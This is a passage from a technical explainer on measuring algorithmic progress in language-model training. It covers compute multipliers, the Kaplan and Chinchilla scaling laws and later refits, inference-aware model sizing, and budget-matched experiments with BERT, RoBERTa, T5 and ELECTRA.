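How much of the compute used for these experiments to count depends on how often people will reuse the results. If a method saves 30 units of compute on a run of 100 but took 200 units of experiments to develop, it saves compute overall only after seven such runs. If thousands of teams adopt it, the compute used for the experiments hardly matters. Older methods needed experiments too, but others ran them years ago, so a comparison that counts experiments only for the new method is biased against it. In one case, Kaddour and colleagues did not count the compute used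 to train RHO loss's helper model, because many later runs could share that model.

### The compute multiplier

Once two methods have had fair runs, the usual summary is the compute multiplier. For a stated loss L,

M(L) = compute the old method needs to reach L / compute the new method needs to reach L

To compare a new training method with an old one, researchers train the old method at several compute budgets, fit a curve to the losses and read off the budget at which the curve reaches the new method's loss. Dividing that budget by the new method's budget gives what Epoch AI calls the compute efficiency gain. Epoch AI multiplies a run's actual compute by this gain to get its "effective compute". Wen and colleagues measured budgets in tokens instead of FLOPs. The two are proportional when the model's size is fixed, apart from the optimizer's extra work.

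Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell roughly as C^−0.05 when they split each budget well. Say the new method's loss is 5% lower at the same budget. The old method then needs its compute to grow by a factor M with

M^−0.05 = 0.95, so M = (1/0.95)^20 ≈ 2.8

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Small errors in loss therefore become large errors in the compute multiplier. A speed-up of 1.1, for example, corresponds to a loss only 0.5% lower.

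This calculation assumes that the loss could fall to zero. Text is partly unpredictable, so many later scaling laws include a floor. If the loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.5, the part above the floor must shrink as C^−0.2 to give the same slope at that point. A 5% lower loss then corresponds to 3.1 times as much compute instead of 2.8, and a 10% lower loss to 12.9 times instead of 8.2. Large multipliers therefore depend heavily on the chosen formula.

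The next example has no floor, but the new method's loss falls faster, as C^−0.06. Measure compute in units of the budget at which the two methods are equally good. To match a new-method run with compute C, the old method needs an amount X with

X^−0.05 = C^−0.06, so X = C^1.2 and M = X/C = C^0.2

| New method's compute | Old method's compute for the same loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
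| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 251 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 63,000 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 15,800,000 | 15.8 |

No single multiplier describes this method, because it is worse than the old one below a budget of 1 and its advantage keeps growing above that. Even at a budget of a million, the multiplier depends on which method has that budget. It is 15.8 if the new method does and 10 if the old method does.

A method's compute multiplier can change with scale. In measurements from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reported by Epoch AI, switching from an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, to a transformer saved a factor of 6.3 in compute at 10^15 FLOPs and 26 at 3 × 10^16. Between those two budgets, the multiplier grew roughly as C^0.42, where C is the compute budget. Extending the curves to 10^23 FLOPs gives a multiplier of more than 20,000, but the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17. Multipliers can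 also shrink with scale. The Muon optimizer's multiplier fell as model size grew in tests by Wen and colleagues.

### Separating data from method

Millidge proposed a crossed design, in which both methods train on both collections of text at the same budget. Other researchers ran this experiment in 2026. These invented benchmark scores show how to read the results.

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
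| Old method | 40 | 50 |
| New method | 44 | 56 |

The new method adds 4 points on the old data and 6 on the new, so its main effect is the average, 5. The new data add 10 points with the old method and 12 with the new one, for a main effect of 11. The interaction is the 2-point difference between 6 and 4, which means the new method helps slightly more on the new data. Without results for all four combinations of method and data, a team would credit the method with 4 points if it changed the method first, but 6 if it changed the data first.

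The interaction is also the hardest part to measure. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the standard error is 1 point for a main effect and 2 points for the interaction, so the interaction in this table could be chance. Each of the four combinations also needs its own tuning and its own split between model size and tokens. Otherwise the old method may do badly on the new data only because it still uses settings tuned for the old data.

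Held-out loss cannot be used to fill in such a grid. Suppose model A trains on forum posts and model B on an encyclopedia. On forum posts, A has a loss of 2.0 bits and B has 2.8, while on encyclopedia text A has 3.0 and B has 2.2. If each model is scored on held-out text from its own collection, A has the lower loss, 2.0 against 2.2, but that may only mean that forum posts are easier to predict. On a shared test set, the winner depends on the mixture of text, and A wins only when more than half of it is forum posts.

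Loss is a much better guide when the training text stays the same. Lourie and colleagues trained two transformer designs on the same data and found that models with equal loss had similar accuracy on several simple tests, regardless of design. They warn that this no longer holds when the data changes.

Benchmark scores avoid the problem because every model answers the same questions, whatever it trained on. But the choice of questions determines which data look good, and someone can select training text to suit the test. Scores are also noisy. A model that gets 70% of 1,000 questions right has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If doubling the compute adds 2 points, an error of that size changes the compute estimate by a factor of about 1.6. Small gains in loss may not improve benchmark scores at all. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at 1.2 billion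 parameters, but averaged 66.98 on ten benchmarks against AdamW's 67.15.

### Whether small runs predict large ones

Careful comparisons mostly use small models because they take much less compute to train. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. One run with a billion parameters then uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

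Lourie and colleagues argue that results from models this small, which many researchers consider unreliable, suffer mainly from too little tuning. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, no usable law appeared. With 64 a law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A small experiment that tries only a few settings may therefore mostly measure which method happened to get better ones.

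Even with good tuning, predictions become unreliable further from the data. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The fits agreed near the measured sizes but diverged beyond them, mainly because their estimates of the floor differed.

Lourie and colleagues also tried their approach on whether a transformer should rescale its numbers before each processing step (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). The field took almost three years to settle on pre-norm. In the small experiments, pre-norm was easier to tune and improved faster over the sizes they tested. The fitted curves predicted that post-norm would eventually win if each design could have its own floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if the two shared one. They chose pre-norm on the evidence as a whole, but they knew the accepted answer in advance, so this is a weaker test of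 the approach than an open question would be.

Optimizer studies give mixed evidence on whether good settings for large models can be predicted from smaller ones. Wen and colleagues used smaller models to predict good AdamW settings at 1.2 billion parameters, and the resulting loss was within 0.003 of the best they could find. Xin predicted the best weight decay for the largest of three models from the two smaller ones and overshot by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. This error raised the loss by up to 0.002 bits per byte, while the gain under study was only 0.005.

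Wen and colleagues also extrapolated their loss curves and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* reports an 8-billion-parameter run in which the Hyperball variant of Muon reached a final loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. That run used a different version of Muon and manually chosen settings, so it doesn't refute the prediction, but it is a reason not to dismiss an optimizer based only on extrapolated loss curves.

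All of this concerns changes to the method. Lourie and colleagues think small experiments have limited power to predict how changes to the data will affect large runs, because loss no longer tracks ability when the data changes, and benchmark scores do not scale reliably enough to replace loss.

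## How to divide a fixed budget between model size and data

After choosing its text and training method, a team still has to decide how large a model to train. Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, so a model with twice the parameters can process only half as many tokens on the same budget. The same trade-off appeared on a small scale in the word2vec grid, where the best vector length rose with the compute budget.

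A strict data-first view would favour a small model trained on as much text as possible. Another view is that neither text nor model size deserves priority, because a model can be too small to make use of all its text or too large to train on enough text within the budget. The best split is the one where a little extra compute would lower the loss equally whether it went to parameters or tokens.

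### Very large models on modest data

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. They trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 131 billion tokens including repeats. The learning rate rose for the first 3,000 steps and then fell to zero by the last.

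They described the results with a formula that adds a term for model size to a term for training time:

loss = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

Here S is the number of training steps, adjusted to the equivalent number for very large batches. The loss uses natural logarithms, so one unit equals 1.44 bits. The time term shrinks quickly, from 0.31 after 10,000 steps to 0.03 after 250,000. The size term shrinks slowly. It is 2.35 for a model with a billion parameters, and doubling the model lowers it by about 5%, or 0.12. After the early steps, a larger model therefore reduces the loss more than longer training does. For this reason, Kaplan and colleagues advised training very large models and stopping well before the loss levels off.

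Kaplan and colleagues measured the best model size at each compute budget C and found that the number of parameters N grew as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for tokens. With 100 times the compute, a team following this rule would make its model 29 times as large and train it on only 3.5 times as many tokens. They saw that the rule could not hold at every scale, because at around 10^12 parameters it predicted a lower loss than their own law relating loss to dataset size allowed for so few tokens.

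The largest models of the next two years fit this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

### Equal growth in size and data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reopened the question at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most of these models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million. Hoffmann and colleagues also gave each run a learning-rate schedule that ended with its own token budget. They estimated the best split in three ways:

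1. They trained each model size for four different lengths of time. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss. The best model size grew as C^0.50.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs and trained models of many sizes on each. At every budget, the loss plotted against model size formed a valley, and they fitted a parabola to find the bottom. The best size grew as C^0.49.
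3. They fitted one formula to all the final losses and calculated the best split from it. The best size grew as C^0.46.

By all three estimates, model size and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. With 100 times the compute, a team would make its model about 10 times as large and train it on about 10 times as many tokens. The second method gave similar exponents on other text: 0.50 on C4 (a collection of web pages) and 0.53 on computer code.

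Hoffmann and colleagues also compared Kaplan's rule with their own at 10^21 FLOPs. Kaplan's rule gave an optimal size of about 4.7 billion parameters, and theirs gave about 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one reached a lower loss.

### Finding the point of equal returns

The third method rests on this formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss no model can get below. A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to limited training text. Since C = 6ND, the budget fixes the product of N and D at K = C/6. The best split follows in four steps.

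1. Replace D with K/N, so that the loss depends only on N:
 loss = E + A × N^−α + B × K^−β × N^β
2. At the bottom of the valley, a small change in N leaves the loss unchanged, so the derivative is zero:
 −αA × N^(−α−1) + βB × K^−β × N^(β−1) = 0
3. Multiply by N and put D back in:
 αA/N^α = βB/D^β
4. Solve for N, and then use D = K/N:
 N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

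The left side of step 3 is proportional to the loss removed by 1% more parameters, and the right side to the loss removed by 1% more tokens. Either change takes 1% more compute. If the two sides differ, the team can lower its loss with the same total compute by shifting some from the smaller side to the larger.

In step 4, a larger β, the exponent for data, makes the best model size grow faster with compute. If β is large, extra text soon removes most of the loss due to limited text, so model size becomes the main obstacle and takes the larger share of any new compute. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.4, for example, N grows as C^(2/3) and D as C^(1/3). If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of C, and the best number of tokens per parameter stays the same at every budget.

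### Gopher against Chinchilla

The constants matter, and DeepMind's published values were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of DeepMind's runs by reading positions and colours from a published chart, then refitted the formula.

| Constants | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
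| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the difference to two mistakes. DeepMind's program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting stop too early. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 10^11 tokens. DeepMind's reported range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. They estimate the exponent at 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02.

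DeepMind tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using roughly the same compute as it had for Gopher. The table applies the formula to both models.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute by 6ND | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Original constants: loss from limited size | 0.053 | 0.085 |
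| Original constants: loss from limited text | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Original constants: total loss with floor | 1.967 | 1.921 |
| Refitted constants: loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Refitted constants: loss from limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Refitted constants: total loss with floor | 2.000 | 1.974 |

With either set of constants, limited text hurts Gopher far more than limited size does. Under the refitted formula, 1% more tokens would have helped Gopher 2.8 times as much as 1% more parameters. For Chinchilla, the two gains are within 3% of each other, so it is almost exactly at that formula's optimum. The refitted formula puts the best split of Chinchilla's budget at 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. The original constants put it at 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind chose a size at the upper end of the range its three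 methods predicted.

The measured results agree with the formula about which model is better.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Natural Questions, with 64 examples | 28.2% | 35.5% |

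Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in only four of the 57 MMLU subjects. But it differed from Gopher in more than the split between model size and data. Chinchilla also used AdamW instead of an older optimizer, kept a higher-precision copy of its parameters during training and had a slightly different tokenizer. In a test with 680 million parameters, AdamW and the extra precision clearly lowered the loss. Chinchilla also had 17% more compute by the 6ND formula. Hoffmann and colleagues listed having only two comparable runs at this scale as a limitation. The size of the gain is therefore less certain than its direction, which the 400 smaller runs also support.

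### Does Chinchilla support the data-first view?

Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more text, outperformed Gopher at nearly equal compute, as the data-first view predicts. The third view also predicts this result, because Gopher was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on. The two views differ in what they predict if the model is shrunk further. The next table applies the refitted formula to five ways to split Chinchilla's budget between model size and data. The last column gives the share of that budget that a model at the optimum would need to reach the same loss.

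| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | Budget needed at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 1.25 | 1.992 | 53% |
| 140 billion | 700 billion | 5 | 1.978 | 86% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.974 | 100% |
| 35 billion | 2.8 trillion | 80 | 1.979 | 83% |
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 320 | 1.994 | 50% |

A model with 17.5 billion parameters and 16 times as much text as Gopher would do about as badly as one of Gopher's size. Hoffmann and colleagues found the same pattern at nine smaller budgets, with a higher loss on both sides of the best model size. Chinchilla therefore beat Gopher by correcting a bad split between size and text. Its result gives no reason to favour text once the split is right, and the advice from there is to increase both together.

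The table also shows that small errors in model size waste little compute. Missing the best size by a factor of two wastes about a sixth of the compute, and missing it by a factor of four wastes about half. The disagreement between the original and the refitted constants therefore mattered little for a model of Chinchilla's size. Kaplan's rule was more harmful because its error grew with the budget.

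### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with OpenAI's result to OpenAI's learning-rate schedule. The schedule lasted 131 billion tokens, so runs that stopped much earlier looked worse than they should have, which could distort the estimate of the best split between model size and data.

Two studies from 2024 found that the learning-rate schedule mattered little. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) instead attributes the disagreement between the two laws to OpenAI's choice to leave the vocabulary out of the parameter count, which understates the size of small models most. By Pearce and Song's formula for DeepMind's models, a model with 1 million parameters in its layers has 5.7 million in total, and one with 1 billion in its layers has 1.05 billion. The layers grow 1,000-fold between these models but the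 whole model grows only 182-fold, so counting only the layers makes the best model size seem to grow faster than it does.

They then used the refitted Chinchilla formula to simulate models in OpenAI's range of sizes, counting only the parameters in the layers. The best size grew with compute as C^0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73, although the formula that generated the data has an exponent of 0.51. When they trained five tiny models, the exponent was 0.49 for total parameters and 0.74 for the layers only.

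*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested the explanation on a larger scale. It reproduced OpenAI's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected the set-up one step at a time, using more than 900 runs in total. The figures are for RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages.

| Set-up | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
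|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's choices | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also count the output layer's compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to the budget | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

OpenAI's warmup, the early stage in which the learning rate rises, lasted 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the best total training length for some small models. Those models had to train past their best length to finish it, so the best number of tokens came out too high at small budgets and seemed to grow slowly from there. The batch size caused a similar problem. With half a million tokens per step, the best small models took only a few hundred steps, which is probably too few.

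Both reconciliations agree that matching the learning-rate decay to the budget lowered the loss substantially but hardly moved the best split. They also agree that the vocabulary mattered, but differ on how much of the gap between 0.84 and 0.50 it explains. In the runs by Porian and colleagues, counting the output layer closed a little over a third of that gap, and warmup and tuning closed the rest. Their evidence is stronger, since Pearce and Song relied on a simulation and on models with fewer than 5 million parameters. OpenAI's error therefore came mostly from small models that were poorly set up.

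*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the Chinchilla analysis with different parameter counts, including some with deliberate errors. The recommended ratio of tokens to parameters changed little, though systematic errors could make it vary with the compute budget.

### Counting the compute used to run the model

The compute-optimal split accounts only for training compute. After training, a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations for each token it processes or generates, so a larger model takes more compute for as long as people use it.

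*LLaMA* (2023) introduced a family of open language models from Meta, built on the argument that a small model trained for longer ends up cheaper than a large one of equal quality. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with 10 billion parameters should be trained on about 200 billion tokens, but Meta's model with 7 billion parameters was still improving after a trillion tokens.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the argument into a calculation. They fixed the quality of the model and minimised the total compute,

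6 × N × D + 2 × N × I

where I is the number of tokens the model will process in use. Repeating the earlier derivation with this total gives a new condition for the best split:

αA/N^α = (1 + I/(3D)) × βB/D^β

Each token the model processes in use takes a third as much compute as a training token. If people will run three times as many tokens through the model as it trained on, use will take as much compute as training. The team should then train a smaller model on more text, up to the point where 1% more parameters would lower the loss twice as much as 1% more training tokens.

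In one example from Sardana and colleagues, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects to run it on 2 trillion tokens. By the original Chinchilla constants, that model takes about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOPs to train and 5.2 × 10^22 to run. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about twice as much text to match it. Training the smaller model takes 5.6 × 10^22 FLOPs, but running it takes only 2.8 × 10^22, and Sardana and colleagues put the total saving at 17%. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, they recommended 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the text, which saves 28%.

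These examples rely on a formula fitted to runs with at most about 100 tokens per parameter. To test higher ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling as the ratio rose, and scores on a broad set of benchmarks improved with it. They also grouped their runs by tokens per parameter, as Gadre and colleagues had done in an earlier study of training past the optimum. The loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate in all groups between 20 and 500 tokens per parameter. But when they fitted the formula only to runs with typical ratios, it overestimated how much the extra text would help, so the real savings are probably smaller than 17% and 28%.

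Developers have gone much further than these examples. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) note in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens, 13 times the Chinchilla ratio. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter, which is more than 90 times the ratio. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that Meta trained the smaller models far past the compute-optimal point to make them cheaper to run.

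### When longer training makes a model worse

Developers usually fine-tune a model after pretraining and before release, training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to follow instructions. Springer and colleagues tested whether longer pretraining still helps after fine-tuning. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each copy on the same instructions.

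Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on a test of instruction following and about 2% on standard benchmarks. It did no better than a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so half of its pretraining compute brought no benefit after fine-tuning.

The checkpoints came from one long run and were saved at different learning rates, which could have caused the difference. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, letting the learning rate fall to zero in each run. Longer pretraining again made the models more fragile, in that adding random noise of a fixed size to their parameters reduced their ability to predict text by more. At first, the gain from extra text outweighs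 this growing sensitivity, but beyond some point it no longer does.

The effect did not appear in a model with 7 billion parameters at up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be less susceptible, or this one may not have trained for long enough. It had trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, while the decline in OLMo-1B began above 2,000. Llama 3's smallest model, at almost 1,900, is near that range, but Springer and colleagues did not test it. Their results support choosing the length of pretraining by scores after fine-tuning instead of by pretraining loss.

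### When text should take the larger share

With the refitted constants, α and β are 0.35 and 0.37, each with a standard error of 0.02. They are too close to tell apart, which is why model size and the amount of text grow together. This may not hold for other kinds of data. In *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, Sous and Winer (2026) studied a simplified mathematical model in which the two exponents differ because some useful features of the data are rare, such as the name of an uncommon tumour or the signs of a financial crisis. If no training example contains such a feature, a model can't learn what it means, however large it is.

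A rough version of their argument shows the effect on the split. Number the features from most to least common, and suppose feature j appears in a share 1/j^(1+s) of the examples, where a larger s makes rare features rarer. A model with N parameters can learn about N features. But D examples contain only about D^(1/(1+s)) different features. With s = 1, a million examples reveal about a thousand. The loss depends on how many features the model has missed, so if it falls as N^−α when size is the limit, it falls as D^(−α/(1+s)) when data is the limit. Using α/(1+s) for β in the earlier formulas gives

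N ∝ C^(1/(2+s)) and D ∝ C^((1+s)/(2+s))

With s = 1, model size grows as C^(1/3) and data as C^(2/3), so 1,000 times as much compute should allow a model 10 times as large and 100 times as much data. When s is zero or less, the data cover even the rare features well enough, and model size and data again grow at the same rate.

This is a good reason to expect that text should get more than half of any growth in the budget in fields where knowledge is scattered thinly, such as rare diseases. The evidence that it applies to ordinary web text is weak. Sous and Winer cite DeepMind's unequal exponents as a sign that the two can differ, but the refit removed most of that difference. They also assume that the model trains until it can learn nothing more from its examples, and they note that the effect may not appear in a model that sees its data only once or a few times.

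### What the laws cover

Each scaling law describes the loss on similar text for one mixture of training text and one way of training. The exponent barely changed between DeepMind's web text and code, but the best ratio of tokens to parameters can change with data quality. Bi and colleagues, cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, found that better text calls for fewer tokens per parameter. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that differences in the formula, training set-up, evaluation and curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions.

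The formula also simplifies by adding separate terms for model size and text, which implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which size and text interact. On one collection of runs, its error in predicting larger models was 0.47, against 1.48 for the Chinchilla formula, but the two were about equal on the most distant predictions. Fitting a formula to runs at a single ratio of tokens to parameters is particularly risky. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the formulas to such runs and then predicted runs at other ratios. The Chinchilla formula explained on average 78% of the variation in loss, and Kaplan's explained 50%.

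Finally, the laws assume that a team can always get more fresh text. By DeepMind's first method, a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion needs 216 trillion. A developer who runs out of suitable text first has to train a larger model than the compute-optimal one, repeat the text or find a better use for the compute.

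## Fixed-budget experiments with BERT-style text encoders

The scaling-law studies mostly judged models by how well they predict the next token. Text encoders allow a more direct test of representations. The best known is BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018. Word2vec gives "bank" the same vector wherever it occurs, while BERT computes each token's vector from the whole passage, so "bank" gets a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan". BERT is trained by masked language modelling. The training program picks 15% of the tokens, hides most of them behind a marker, and trains the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. This objective resembles that of word2vec's CBOW model.

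After pretraining, researchers add a small output layer to the encoder and fine-tune it on labelled examples of each downstream task, so the scores depend mostly on what the representations contain. A text generator's scores also depend on the wording of the prompt, how the model picks each next word and any later training to follow instructions. Encoders are also small (the base version of BERT has 110 million parameters), so a research group can train one many times with different settings.

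### The same network with more text and more training

In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture but changed its training. They began with the base model and BERT's original text, about 16 GB of Wikipedia and books. Their own version of BERT, with a tuned learning rate, scored 78.3 on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test, against 76.3 for the published model. None of their deliberate changes at this size made as large a difference. Dropping BERT's second objective, predicting whether two passages are consecutive, raised the SQuAD score from 78.7 to 79.1. With compute and passes over the text held equal, raising the batch size from 256 to about 2,000 sequences cut perplexity from 3.99 to 3.68 and raised accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, from 84.7% to 85.2%. A batch size of 8,000 did not improve accuracy.

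They then combined these changes in a model of about 355 million parameters, which they trained on roughly BERT's text, then on ten times as much text for the same number of steps, and then on that larger set for more steps. The GLUE column averages eight tasks. The compute ratios come from FLOP counts in *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020), scaled by the number of steps for the fourth row.

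| Training run | Text | Compute relative to BERT | SQuAD 2.0 | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, as published | 16 GB | 1 | 81.8 | 84.0 |
| RoBERTa, 100,000 steps | 16 GB | 3.4 | 87.3 | 87.8 |
| RoBERTa, 100,000 steps | 160 GB | 3.4 | 87.7 | 87.9 |
| RoBERTa, 300,000 steps | 160 GB | about 10 | 88.7 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa, 500,000 steps | 160 GB | 17 | 89.4 | 88.9 |

Training on ten times as much text with the same compute added 0.4 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.1 on GLUE, about 5% and 2% of the total gain over BERT. Training five times as long then added 1.7 and 1.0 points. Scores on RTE, a small GLUE task, fell 1.8 points with the extra text, probably by chance. Without RTE, the extra text still added only 0.3 points on GLUE.

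The extra text may help more than the measured gain, because Liu and colleagues compared the two collections only in their shortest run. Even that run passed over the small collection more than a hundred times. The longest run would have repeated it more than 600 times, and the extra text may have mattered more there. They also acknowledged that the larger collection was more diverse, so the experiment does not separate the effect of size from that of variety.

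The largest step in the table, from BERT to the first RoBERTa run, combines better settings with 3.4 times the compute. XLNet, a competing encoder from the same year, also made two changes at once. It added nearly ten times the text and trained on four times as many sequences, so it is unclear which one produced the gain.

### Four times the compute

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5, examined how best to use four times as much compute as its baseline. T5 combines an encoder with a text generator, each about the size of BERT-base. The baseline had 220 million parameters and trained on 34 billion tokens of web text without repeating any of it.

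| Use of the compute | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| 4 times the training steps | 85.3 | 82.5 | 74.7 |
| 4 times the batch size | 84.6 | 82.5 | 74.6 |
| 2 times the model size, 2 times the steps | 86.2 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| 4 times the model size | 85.9 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| 4 separate models, outputs averaged | 84.8 | 83.1 | 71.7 |

Using a larger model improved T5 more than training for longer on all three tests. The baseline had already processed about 156 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind's Chinchilla work later supported a ratio of about 20 for text generators. If the optimum for T5 is anywhere near that, the baseline was too small for the amount of text it was trained on. Averaging four models did best on summarisation and on two of the three translation tests, but hardly helped on SuperGLUE.

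A later experiment in the same paper compared extra text with better methods. The baseline scored 83.3 on GLUE. Training it on 32 times as many tokens, about a trillion, raised the score to 84.8. T5-Base, which is the same size and used the same trillion tokens, scored 86.0 because of changes to the method. Its objective hides short runs of tokens instead of single ones, its pretraining includes labelled tasks, and its developers fine-tuned it on each task separately. The extra tokens added 2.1 points on SQuAD and 2.5 on SuperGLUE, and the changes to the method added 2.4 and 1.7 respectively.

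The changes to the method were therefore worth about as much as 32 times the text and compute. Some of that gain comes from data, since labelled examples are additional training material. The trillion-token baseline scored 84.8 on GLUE, below the 85.3 of the model that trained for four times the steps. That model also had four times as much fine-tuning, which may explain the difference. Either way, a model of this size gained little from text beyond the first 140 billion tokens.

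### Learning from every token

BERT processes every token in a passage but learns only from predicting the 15% selected for masking. Clark and colleagues designed ELECTRA to learn from every token. A small masked language model replaces some of the tokens with plausible words, so that "the pilot landed the plane" might become "the pilot painted the plane". The main model then predicts whether each token is the original. After training, the researchers discard the small model. They describe ELECTRA as a massively scaled-up version of CBOW with negative sampling, with a transformer in place of the averaged vectors and false words drawn from a trained model instead of from word frequencies.

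ELECTRA takes more compute per step than BERT because it trains two networks. To match total compute, Clark and colleagues trained their small BERT for 1.5 million steps and their small ELECTRA for 1 million. They trained the small and base models on BERT's pretraining data and the large models on 33 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Training FLOPs | BERT, GLUE | ELECTRA, GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1.4 × 10^18 | 75.1 | 79.9 |
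| 110 million | 6.4 × 10^19 | 82.2 | 85.1 |
| 335 million | 7.1 × 10^20 | 87.2 | 89.0 |

The small ELECTRA scored 76.0 with an eighth of its full compute and 74.1 with a sixteenth, so it matched the small BERT's 75.1 with roughly 8 to 16 times less compute. That multiplier may be too high, because the small models had trained to convergence and BERT may have come close to 75.1 well before the end of training. No multiplier exists for scores clearly above 75.1, because a BERT of that size would not reach them with any amount of compute.

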